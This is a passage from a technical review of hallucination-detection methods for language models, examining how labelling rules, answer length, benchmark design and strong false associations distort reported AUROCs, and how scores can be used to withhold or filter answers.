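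A typical rule counts an answer as wrong if the F1 score for its word overlap with the reference is below 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words fails, however accurate it is. If the reference is the full sentence, the incorrect answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

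*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much these labels affect published results. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B about 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once by asking GPT-4o mini whether the answer was correct. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

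Three human annotators judged 200 of Mistral's answers as a check on ROUGE and GPT-4o mini. Both methods caught 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong. But the annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers. On the full datasets, ROUGE separated the answers GPT-4o mini labelled right from those it labelled wrong with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral.

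The table shows how the choice of labels affected six detection scores, averaged over the three datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were according to the model.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, GPT judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Effective rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Hidden Score | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
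| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The choice of labels affected both how well each method seemed to work and which seemed best. With word-overlap labels, EigenScore looked better than semantic entropy for both Llama and Mistral, and effective rank looked better than semantic entropy for Llama. With labels from the GPT judge, semantic entropy was clearly ahead of EigenScore and effective rank.

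The largest change was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure instead of the original, which would give 31%. Both percentages understate the practical loss, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

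Showing the models five example answers before each question reduced the problem. For Llama, the average AUROC of EigenScore was then 0.76 with word-overlap labels and 0.75 with labels from the GPT judge. The examples probably taught the model to answer in the same short format as the references, so fewer correct answers were marked wrong for being too long.

Random labelling mistakes would do less damage than mistakes tied to length. If half the answers are right and a share *e* of all labels is flipped at random, the measured AUROC satisfies

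$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}-0.5=(1-2e)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

Random labelling mistakes pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but cannot push it past that unless most labels are wrong. In the image-description experiments, Atabuzzaman and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's labels for 372 claims, and a person agreed with 86% of them. Even if every disagreement were a random mistake by GPT-5.4, correcting for such mistakes would raise the AUROC for mid-to-late stability on invoices only from 0.575 to about 0.60. Poor labels are therefore unlikely to explain why that score worked so badly.

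### Length as a detector

Even with the GPT judge's better labels, wrong answers still tended to be longer and to vary more in length. *The Illusion of Progress* used this pattern to build three detectors that use only token counts. The table compares their average AUROCs with those of more complicated methods, all measured with five example answers in the prompt.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
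| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Counting the tokens of one answer worked about as well as effective rank, which needs ten answers and access to the hidden states. The average length of the ten answers beat effective rank with both models, and it beat EigenScore with Mistral. Semantic entropy beat the best of the three length measures in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost narrowly in one.

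EigenScore and effective rank may partly measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. The Hidden Score's correlations were much weaker, at −0.19 and 0.31. Perplexity's correlation was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so a score's relationship with length can reverse between two models of similar size. If wrong answers are longer in both models, length would make the same score look like a good detector in one and a bad detector in the other.

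The researchers suggest that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Refusals are a simpler explanation for some of the difference in length, because they count as hallucinations here and a polite refusal can be longer than a one-word answer.

These results affect dispersion and drift differently. Ding and colleagues found lower dispersion in wrong answers. If those answers were also longer, the bias in the formula would have raised their measured dispersion and made the difference look smaller than it was. The bias could even reverse such a difference. Suppose right answers have five tokens and a true variance of 1, while wrong answers have ten tokens and a true variance of 0.95. The expected squared distances are 0.80 for the right answers and 0.86 for the wrong ones, so the wrong answers look more spread out even though their tokens vary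 less.

Drift was also lower for wrong answers, but longer wrong answers could produce the same effect. With the shared and independent updates in the earlier example, the expected squared update would be 1.2 for a five-token right answer and 1.1 for a ten-token wrong answer. A researcher who saw only these figures might conclude that the model had refined the right answer more.

These two examples show why any paper that reports a dispersion or drift result should also report the lengths of right and wrong answers. They don't prove anything about GSM8K, where answers are much longer and the *T*-dependent terms are small.

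### Benchmarks that supply the answer

Some benchmarks supply a prewritten right answer and wrong answer for each question. Researchers pass both through the model, which is called teacher forcing, and test whether a detector can use the hidden states to tell them apart. The detector can succeed by recognising differences in wording.

*PARALLAX* examined this problem on six datasets. It classes HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions as teacher-forced, and says that the text given to the model contains both answers. It classes RAGTruth and HaluBench as live generation, where the model writes freely and someone labels the result afterwards. It ran all 22 detectors, counting two variants of its own methods, only on Llama-3.3-70B. It ran just a few on each of the other 11 models, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

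As a control, the researchers measured how similar an answer's wording was to the reference, without using hidden states. The control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flagged any detector whose AUROC was within 0.05 of the control's. Two of their own methods scored 1.00 on both HaluEval and MedHallu, which they attribute to how the benchmarks were built.

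The control is weaker evidence than it looks because it needs the reference answer, which a detector would not have in normal use. If the right answer is the reference, finding it by comparison is trivial. A classifier that saw only the words of the answer would be a fairer test. The researchers also ran a more convincing test, in which the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and the AUROC of their difference probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Part of that fall may be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than planted ones, but 0.96 is clearly a poor indication of how well the probe would work in real use.

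The main methods that still worked were two trained classifiers, the difference probe and SAPLMA, which both reached an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B and did moderately well on TruthfulQA. On RAGTruth, where an answer has to follow from a supplied passage, both did slightly worse than random guessing, at 0.47 and 0.46.

The results in *PARALLAX* don't fully support its conclusion that almost everything else failed. The paper states that all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results table gives one of them 0.78 and another 0.39. It describes MIND and HaloScope, two detectors that need no hallucination labels, as near chance on HaluBench, but both scored 0.67 there. It also gives two different scores for the difference probe on MedHallu, 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

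HaluBench itself may contain clues in its wording. *PARALLAX* shows the text control scoring about 0.50 on live-generation data in a diagram, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table. The best probes still score 0.14 higher than that 0.77, so they probably detect something beyond the wording, though less than a comparison with 0.50 would suggest.

INSIDE, the method that uses EigenScore, had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 on both live-generation datasets. *PARALLAX* reports sampling ten varied answers for this method, but it also reports using greedy decoding for all generation. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the ten answers would be identical and EigenScore would have no variation to measure. If it used greedy decoding here, the result doesn't show how well the method works.

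### Scoring the question and labelling the answer

A comparison on smaller models shows how a benchmark can make it impossible for a whole family of methods to succeed. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 400 items each from TruthfulQA, HaluEval, the fact-checking set FEVER and a synthetic set of simple facts. The models were quantised (their weights were rounded to 4 bits each) to fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

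A linear probe on the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, compared with 0.433 to 0.529 for INSIDE and at most 0.541 for self-consistency, which measures agreement among five sampled answers.

Aiersilan attributes the gap to the design of the test. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" for "The capital of France is", and the label recorded whether the supplied answer was correct. The probe read the hidden state of that answer. INSIDE and self-consistency received only the question and sampled new continuations, so they measured the model's uncertainty about the question, which is the same whichever answer is supplied.

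A score that depends only on the question cannot beat chance in this setting, because it gives the right and wrong answers to each question the same value. Suppose two questions score 0.2 and 0.9. Of the four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer scores higher in one, lower in one and the same in two. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Aiersilan expects sampling methods to recover much of their usual performance when researchers label answers that models wrote. Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore that way and got much better results, but they also used a middle layer instead of the last layer, which Aiersilan used.

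The same kind of mismatch might explain a strange result in *PARALLAX*. A classifier trained on how much hidden states varied across ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA. *PARALLAX* suggests that models repeat common myths consistently, so low variation can accompany false answers on TruthfulQA. But a classifier trained on TruthfulQA should have learned that pattern. Alternatively, the true and false answers to a question may have received the same features, and the random split may have put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A classifier that had learned to associate those features with a false answer would then label the true answer false. The classifier's predictions were not reversed on HaluEval, which also uses pairs, so this explanation is uncertain too.

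The high AUROCs for the probes in the quantised models also need some caution:

- Aiersilan picked the best layer by its AUROC, and each test set had only about 80 items. He estimates that a fixed layer would lose at most 0.02.
- The synthetic set draws on 78 facts but has 200 true items, so most facts must appear more than once. Copies in both the training and test sets would make a perfect score easy.
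- On HaluEval, the spread of attention in the very first layer had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when an answer is true. But evenly spread attention has an entropy of 4.61 over 100 tokens and 4.79 over 120, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that HaluEval's wrong answers are longer. Length could therefore be responsible.

The two papers that tested SAPLMA-style probes also disagree. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Aiersilan reports an AUROC of 0.91 and *PARALLAX* reports 0.66. Both quantized the model to 4 bits and trained a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state, but they differed in prompt format, number of examples and training details. The gap of 0.25 is larger than most of the improvements claimed by papers in this field.

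### A minimum test for a new score

A fair test uses answers that the model wrote itself. The researcher can pair each wrong answer with a right one of nearly the same length in tokens from the same dataset, and leave out any answer that reached the length limit. If the AUROC stays about the same on these pairs, length was not producing the result, and if it rises, differences in length had been lowering it. If the detector is trained, all answers to one question should go into either the training data or the test data.

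The labels should come from people or from a judge that people have checked on a sample of the same answers. Refusals need their own category, because recognising a refusal is much easier than recognising a false claim. Reporting the AUROC under two labelling rules would also show how much it depends on the rule.

Simple baselines should include the answer's length, its average token probability and a classifier given only the answer's words. They should also include asking the model whether its own answer is true, which beat mid-to-late stability in every setting that Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried. A score that does no better than these baselines can still be useful if combining it with them improves the result, so researchers should test the combination too.

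The researcher should also choose the layers, the tokens and the direction of the score (whether higher similarity predicts a right or a wrong answer) before looking at the test data. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a meaningless score typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. If a model has 32 layers and each gives an independent meaningless score, choosing the best layer and whichever direction works would produce an AUROC of about 0.60 on average. Scores from real layers are correlated, which reduces this inflation, but several published AUROCs are not far above 0.60.

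The most useful experiment for resolving the conflict over movement and stability would calculate drift, the inflection-layer score and mid-to-late similarity on the same length-matched answers with the same labels. It would need several models, because the relationship between angles and correctness reversed between two generations of Qwen.

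## When coherence and correctness come apart

Even in a test made fair by careful labels and answers of equal length, a similarity score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if both produce the same kind of hidden states. This can happen when a model has learned a strong association that leads to a false answer.

### The argument for the scores

The case for judging answers by their hidden states depends on stored associations, the links between words or ideas that a model learns in training, such as the link between Australia and Canberra. It has three premises:

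1. When a model answers from a stored association, its hidden states are organised and stable.
2. The scores detect this organisation.
3. Correct answers rest on stored associations more often than wrong answers do.

If all three conditions hold, an answer with a good score is more likely to be correct. Researchers disagree about what the organisation looks like, but even a score that detected associations perfectly would fail to flag wrong answers that also rest on associations.

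Suppose a score gives 1 to every answer that rests on an association and 0 to every other answer. If a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong answers rest on associations, counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

With *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the AUROC is 0.85. If *b* rises to 70%, the AUROC falls to 0.60, even though the score still detects associations perfectly. On questions about popular myths, *b* could even exceed *a*, which would push the AUROC below 0.5.

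### Errors that follow an association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared wrong answers that rest on an association to those that don't. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. When an answer was wrong, they ran the model again but blocked attention to the person's name. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how much this changed the output probabilities. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

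Birthplaces illustrate the difference between associated and unassociated errors. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the two names often occur together in its training text. Suppose it gives "Chicago" a probability of 70%, and blocking its access to Obama's name lowers this to 10%. Treating all other continuations as one outcome gives a divergence of 0.30 between the two distributions. Now suppose the model has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. If blocking her name lowers the probability of "Portland" from 6% to 5%, the divergence is below 0.001. With a threshold of 0.2, "Chicago" would be an associated error and "Portland" an unassociated one.

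Cheang and colleagues contrast the Chicago error with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they present as correct. But Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so the example shows how easily a strong association can be mistaken for a fact.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. This is probably an underestimate. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it and would also be classed as unassociated. Some of the "unassociated" errors may therefore rest on weaker associations.

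### What happens inside the model

A model usually recalls a fact in three steps. Early layers build up a representation of the subject, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. In Llama, associated errors closely resembled correct answers at each step.

The hidden states of the person's name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. Attention also carried much more information from the name to the last token for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors, partly because the labelling rule selects associated errors by their dependence on attention. Cheang and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate test, where they corrupted the hidden states of the name or of the last token. This changed the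 output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

In early layers, the average cosine similarity between the last-token hidden states of different prompts was about 0.9 for every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The shared wording of the prompts keeps the hidden states alike unless the model recalls something about each person, which makes them differ.

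This cosine compares one prompt with another, so it does not measure dispersion (the spread of tokens within an answer) or drift (the movement between layers). The experiment supports the premise that recall leaves a recognisable pattern in the hidden states, and shows that some wrong answers share the pattern. It does not show that dispersion or drift would detect the pattern.

### Detecting each kind of error

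Cheang and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. They trained three probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the relevant kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
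| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector did much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. In Mistral, the probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.63 on associated errors, compared with 0.92 on the others. In Llama, its AUROC on associated errors was 0.69, which is clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers. A probe on a middle layer might find more of it, since this one used only the last layer.

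The overall AUROC of a fixed score depends on how common each kind of error is. If a share *π* of the errors is associated, it is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=\pi\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{assoc}}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{unassoc}}$$

With 16% associated errors, the probability of the answer would have an AUROC of 0.80. Associated errors were only about 1% of all errors for the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, but 29% for the most-viewed. If the AUROCs in the table held for both groups, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.86 on the least-viewed people and 0.75 on the most-viewed. A benchmark full of obscure people can therefore overstate how well a detector would work on the subjects people ask about most.

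Training the model to refuse ran into the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and nearly 30% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that had produced associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

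### Errors that a model repeats

A strong false association should also lead a model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions of SciQ, other errors became much rarer as model size increased, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

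Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SciQ and TriviaQA. They used the same number of each kind of error so that the probes had equal amounts of training data. The table gives the average AUROC across the eight model-dataset pairs.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
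| The model's judgment of its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the sampled answers have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. No correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 when the entropy comes from the same samples. The AUROC was slightly above 0.5 in two of the eight combinations, perhaps because the researchers drew new samples or weighted them by probability. EigenScore and effective rank have the same weakness, because they also treat agreement between answers as a sign of reliability.

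The definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force hidden-state probes to fail, so their lower AUROCs are more informative. Inside the model, self-consistent errors look more like correct answers than other errors do. But an AUROC of 0.81 is far from chance, which suggests that the probes can still detect errors the model repeats.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states and combined it with the probe on the original model. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. Even a small second model helped. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe on Llama3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.813, slightly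 below the original probe's 0.825, but the combination reached 0.845. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states.

### Certain errors despite knowledge

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction, written either in the voice of a child with a school project or as a story about two students taking a test. The model now answered some of them incorrectly. The paper measured the model's certainty with the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

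Each measure's threshold was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above it. With the child's introduction, the base version of Mistral-7B assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors. The version trained to follow instructions assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors, so certainty was a worse guide in the kind of model that most people use.

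Any threshold will misclassify some answers, so the researchers checked whether the high-certainty errors were more than noise. They took the questions on which Llama made such an error after at least one of the two introductions and calculated the share that produced one after both. On TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, this share was 27%, compared with 4% for same-sized random selections of errors. Some questions therefore seem to lead to high-certainty errors regardless of the wording around them.

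The argument about associations does not fully explain these errors. The model has stored the right answer, but something in the prompt leads it to give another one. All three measures of certainty come from the output, so the experiment does not show whether the hidden states are as stable as the probabilities suggest.

### False answers in the right vocabulary

A fabricated answer can be hard to detect because it uses the same words as a true one. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) divides false answers into three types by their position in a space of text vectors. The first type stays close to the question and does not use the source document. The second falls outside the region of plausible answers, for example by inventing an institution. The third stays inside that region but gets a fact wrong, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

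The vectors in this taxonomy come from sentence encoders, separate programs that turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In the main test, one person without expert knowledge, rather than a language model, wrote 212 fabricated answers from memory, and Marín paired each with a correct answer of similar length.

One question was what GROUP BY does in the database query language SQL. The correct answer is that it gathers rows with the same value, but the fabricated answer described splitting a query between machines. The fabricated answer kept the form and vocabulary of a technical explanation, so its vector stayed close to the correct answer's. Another question was how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. The fabricated answer described correcting protein folding, which brought in words from a neighbouring subject and moved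 its vector farther from the correct answer's.

Marín counted how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the fabricated one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 69% to 78% across four encoders, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval, where a language model was instructed to write the false answers. The rate was only 57% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, but 88% in subjects where answers explain how something works.

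On TruthfulQA, the cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.37, so the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. Marín takes this as evidence that encoders cannot distinguish facts from errors that use the same vocabulary. But the dataset's true answers also tend to be longer and more cautious, which could have made them less similar to the question.

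The limits of sentence encoders do not necessarily apply to hidden states. Encoders learn to place related texts close together, an objective that does little to separate "Canberra" from "Sydney". A language model learns to predict the next token, which can depend on which of the two cities the text mentions.

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) tested a different geometric taxonomy on the hidden states of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. Korun used 15 prompts for each of three kinds of failure and repeated the experiment 20 times. Nearly empty prompts such as "It is" were meant to make the model drift into generic text. Ambiguous prompts such as "She picked up the bat and" were meant to make it commit to the wrong meaning. Prompts that combined technical terms in ways the model had almost certainly never seen were meant to expose gaps in its knowledge.

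The average cosine between the hidden states and the nearest cluster centres was 0.985 for the nearly empty and technical prompts and 0.984 for the ambiguous ones. Hidden-state vectors were shortest for the technical prompts in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. This agrees with the shorter vectors that Cheang and colleagues found for unassociated errors. The experiment is weaker evidence about coherent mistakes, because either reading of an ambiguous prompt can be reasonable and nobody checked whether the continuations were wrong.

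### A direction for correctness

Some results suggest that hidden states contain information about correctness that similarity scores do not use. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 multiple-choice questions and ran each possible answer through a model. They averaged the difference between the hidden state of the right answer and those of the wrong ones:

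$$\delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\tilde h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde h_{i,k}^{-}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde h_i^{+}$ is the final hidden state of the right answer to question *i* at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and $\tilde h_{i,k}^{-}$ is that of the *k*-th wrong answer. Both have length 1. A new answer scores higher the further its hidden state points along *δ*.

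As a detector on single answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for answer probability. On TruthfulQA, where strong associations often favour the myth, choosing the answer with this score was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the most probable answer. Part of that advantage may come from the cautious wording of the true answers.

The direction differed for each kind of task. In two of the three models that Armstrong and colleagues examined, the directions for school science questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles. A direction from science questions helped on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA. Finding the right direction therefore requires labelled examples of the same kind of question, whereas a training-free score is meant to work without them.

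### Refusals, late changes and repetition

Hidden states can also look well organised when the model refuses to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. Kazei recorded the hidden state of each question's last token, before the model had written anything. In a plot of the last layer made without the outcome labels, the refusals formed their own cluster, and a group of confident errors also separated from the rest.

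A probe on the hidden state could tell upcoming refusals from upcoming errors with an AUROC of 0.94. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, such as its words or the year it mentioned. For telling right answers from all others, the hidden state improved accuracy by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise. Hidden states added much more information about correctness in another model, Llama 3.2 3B.

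The model wrote its refusals with high probability, so a measure of confidence would rate them as reliable. Because a refusal makes no factual claim, that rating is neither right nor wrong until the researcher decides how to count refusals. Kazei also pushed the hidden state away from refusal, which turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The cluster therefore seems to reflect how the model is about to begin its reply more than what it knows.

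The opposite mismatch occurs when a score that rewards early stability rejects a correct answer, such as the result of a calculation, because the answer settled late.

Repetitive text causes a different problem, because its tokens can be very similar while adding almost no information. Suppose a model gets stuck and writes the same sentence twice. If both copies had exactly the same hidden states, dispersion would not change, because repeating every vector changes neither the average vector nor the distances from it. But the volume on which the Hidden Score is based would fall to zero. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (0, 5) have a dispersion of 2.24 and span an area of 20. Adding a second copy of each leaves the dispersion at 2.24, but the four-dimensional volume spanned by four vectors is zero whenever two of them are identical.

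In a real model, the second copy would have slightly different hidden states because it follows more text, so the volume would be small but not zero. A small volume is supposed to indicate a reliable answer, so the Hidden Score would make the repetitive answer look more reliable. This fits the low scores that Yeats and colleagues found for repetitive answers. Dispersion would also fail to flag a repeated sentence, but it should flag a single word repeated many times, because all the vectors would then be close to their average.

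### False statements and impossible ones

We might expect an incoherence detector to catch statements that contradict themselves, such as "The object is entirely red and not red at the same time," which could never be true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false but doesn't contradict itself, because Sydney could have been the capital.

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for signs of impossibility in the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts consisted of 17 contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles, three variations of each, and a similar but coherent statement for each. The model had to label each prompt as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (an open question that involves no contradiction). It chose the right label 55% of the time and called 58 of the 85 prompts paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

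A probe separated the coherent statements from the rest better than the model's own labels did. At layer 18, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's labels and 0.54 for a classifier that used only the number of tokens. Lee kept all five versions of each case together when he split the data, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a case from training. The result was still statistically significant after he corrected for testing 35 depths.

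With only 17 coherent statements, changing the prediction on one of them shifts the balanced accuracy by about 0.03. Every coherent statement was a rewritten version of an incoherent one, so the probe may have detected something about the rewriting. The study does not include statements that are coherent but false, so it cannot show whether the model represents falsehood and impossibility differently. A probe for coherence should accept both "A square is drawn inside a circle" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because both are coherent even though the second is false.

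### Errors made without knowledge

These scores may still be useful for detecting errors that a model makes because it has no relevant knowledge. The results on people's parents, spouses and birth dates partly support this. In Llama, 84% of the errors were unassociated, and the probe on the last token detected them with an AUROC of 0.93.

But the person's Wikipedia page views reached 0.87 on the same errors without access to the model. Much of the task may therefore be recognising that a question is about someone obscure. Researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers about equally well-known people to find out what hidden states add. The result also may not extend to dispersion, drift or the inflection-layer score, because Cheang and colleagues tested only trained probes.

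In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) looked for missing knowledge by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeating each one with up to 30 paraphrases and several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion, because the knowledge was available. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called it a confabulation. A third group contained questions that the model never answered correctly but on which it expressed uncertainty at least once.

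Methods that estimate uncertainty from internal states detected confabulations better than methods based on the wording of the answer or on agreement between samples. They also detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions, which is consistent with the reply. But all seven uncertainty-based detectors together missed an average of 34% of confabulations, about the same share as for semantic illusions.

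When the researchers allowed the models to say "I don't know" in some of the versions used for labelling, the share of errors classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, because most of these errors moved to the uncertain group. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, although the miss rate varied widely between methods.

Kim, Gal and colleagues also found that the detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to the uncertain group. The researchers count this as a failure because expressing uncertainty is not hallucinating. But the "uncertain" label describes the model's behaviour across all versions of a question, while the detectors are applied only to the original. The model may have answered that version confidently and wrongly, which would justify a high score. On this reading, the detectors work best on errors that the model would acknowledge if prompted to.

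The few remaining errors could be those that rest on a strong false association. A model that had learned to connect Australia only with Sydney would give the same answer to every paraphrase, and nothing would lead it to output "I don't know". The paraphrase test would class this as an error made without accessible knowledge, and the attention test would class it as an associated error. Running both tests on the same questions would show how often the two categories overlap.

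## Using the scores to withhold or filter answers

A score that detects only some errors can still be useful if a program acts on it. The program can show an answer if its score is above a threshold and otherwise abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". It can also split a long answer into claims, score each one and delete those below the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual way to choose a threshold is to score answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its answers, from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Showing all ten gives an error rate of 40%. Showing only the top six lowers it to 17%, and showing only the top three lowers it to zero.

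*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds this way on held-out answers and claims no formal guarantee for new ones. Three right answers in a row could easily be luck, so the strictest threshold in the example might still let many errors through on the next thousand questions.

Even a perfect score has to withhold some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a model is wrong on a share *μ* of questions and the user wants an error rate of at most *α* among the answers shown, the program must withhold at least

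$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time and a target of 10%, the minimum is 33%. Out of 100 answers, the program would withhold 33 wrong ones and show 67, of which 7 would be wrong. A weaker score also withholds right answers, so it has to withhold more in total. A score that ranks answers at random would leave the expected error rate at 40% however many it withheld.

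### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods add a margin to account for chance. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use one to filter image descriptions. They score each claim either by its mid-to-late stability, the hidden-state score described earlier, or by its verification probability, the model's probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

Calibration uses 400 images. For each candidate threshold *λ*, the method deletes the claims that score below it and calculates each description's loss, the share of its remaining claims that are false. A description left with four true claims and one false one has a loss of 20%. If no claims remain, the loss is zero.

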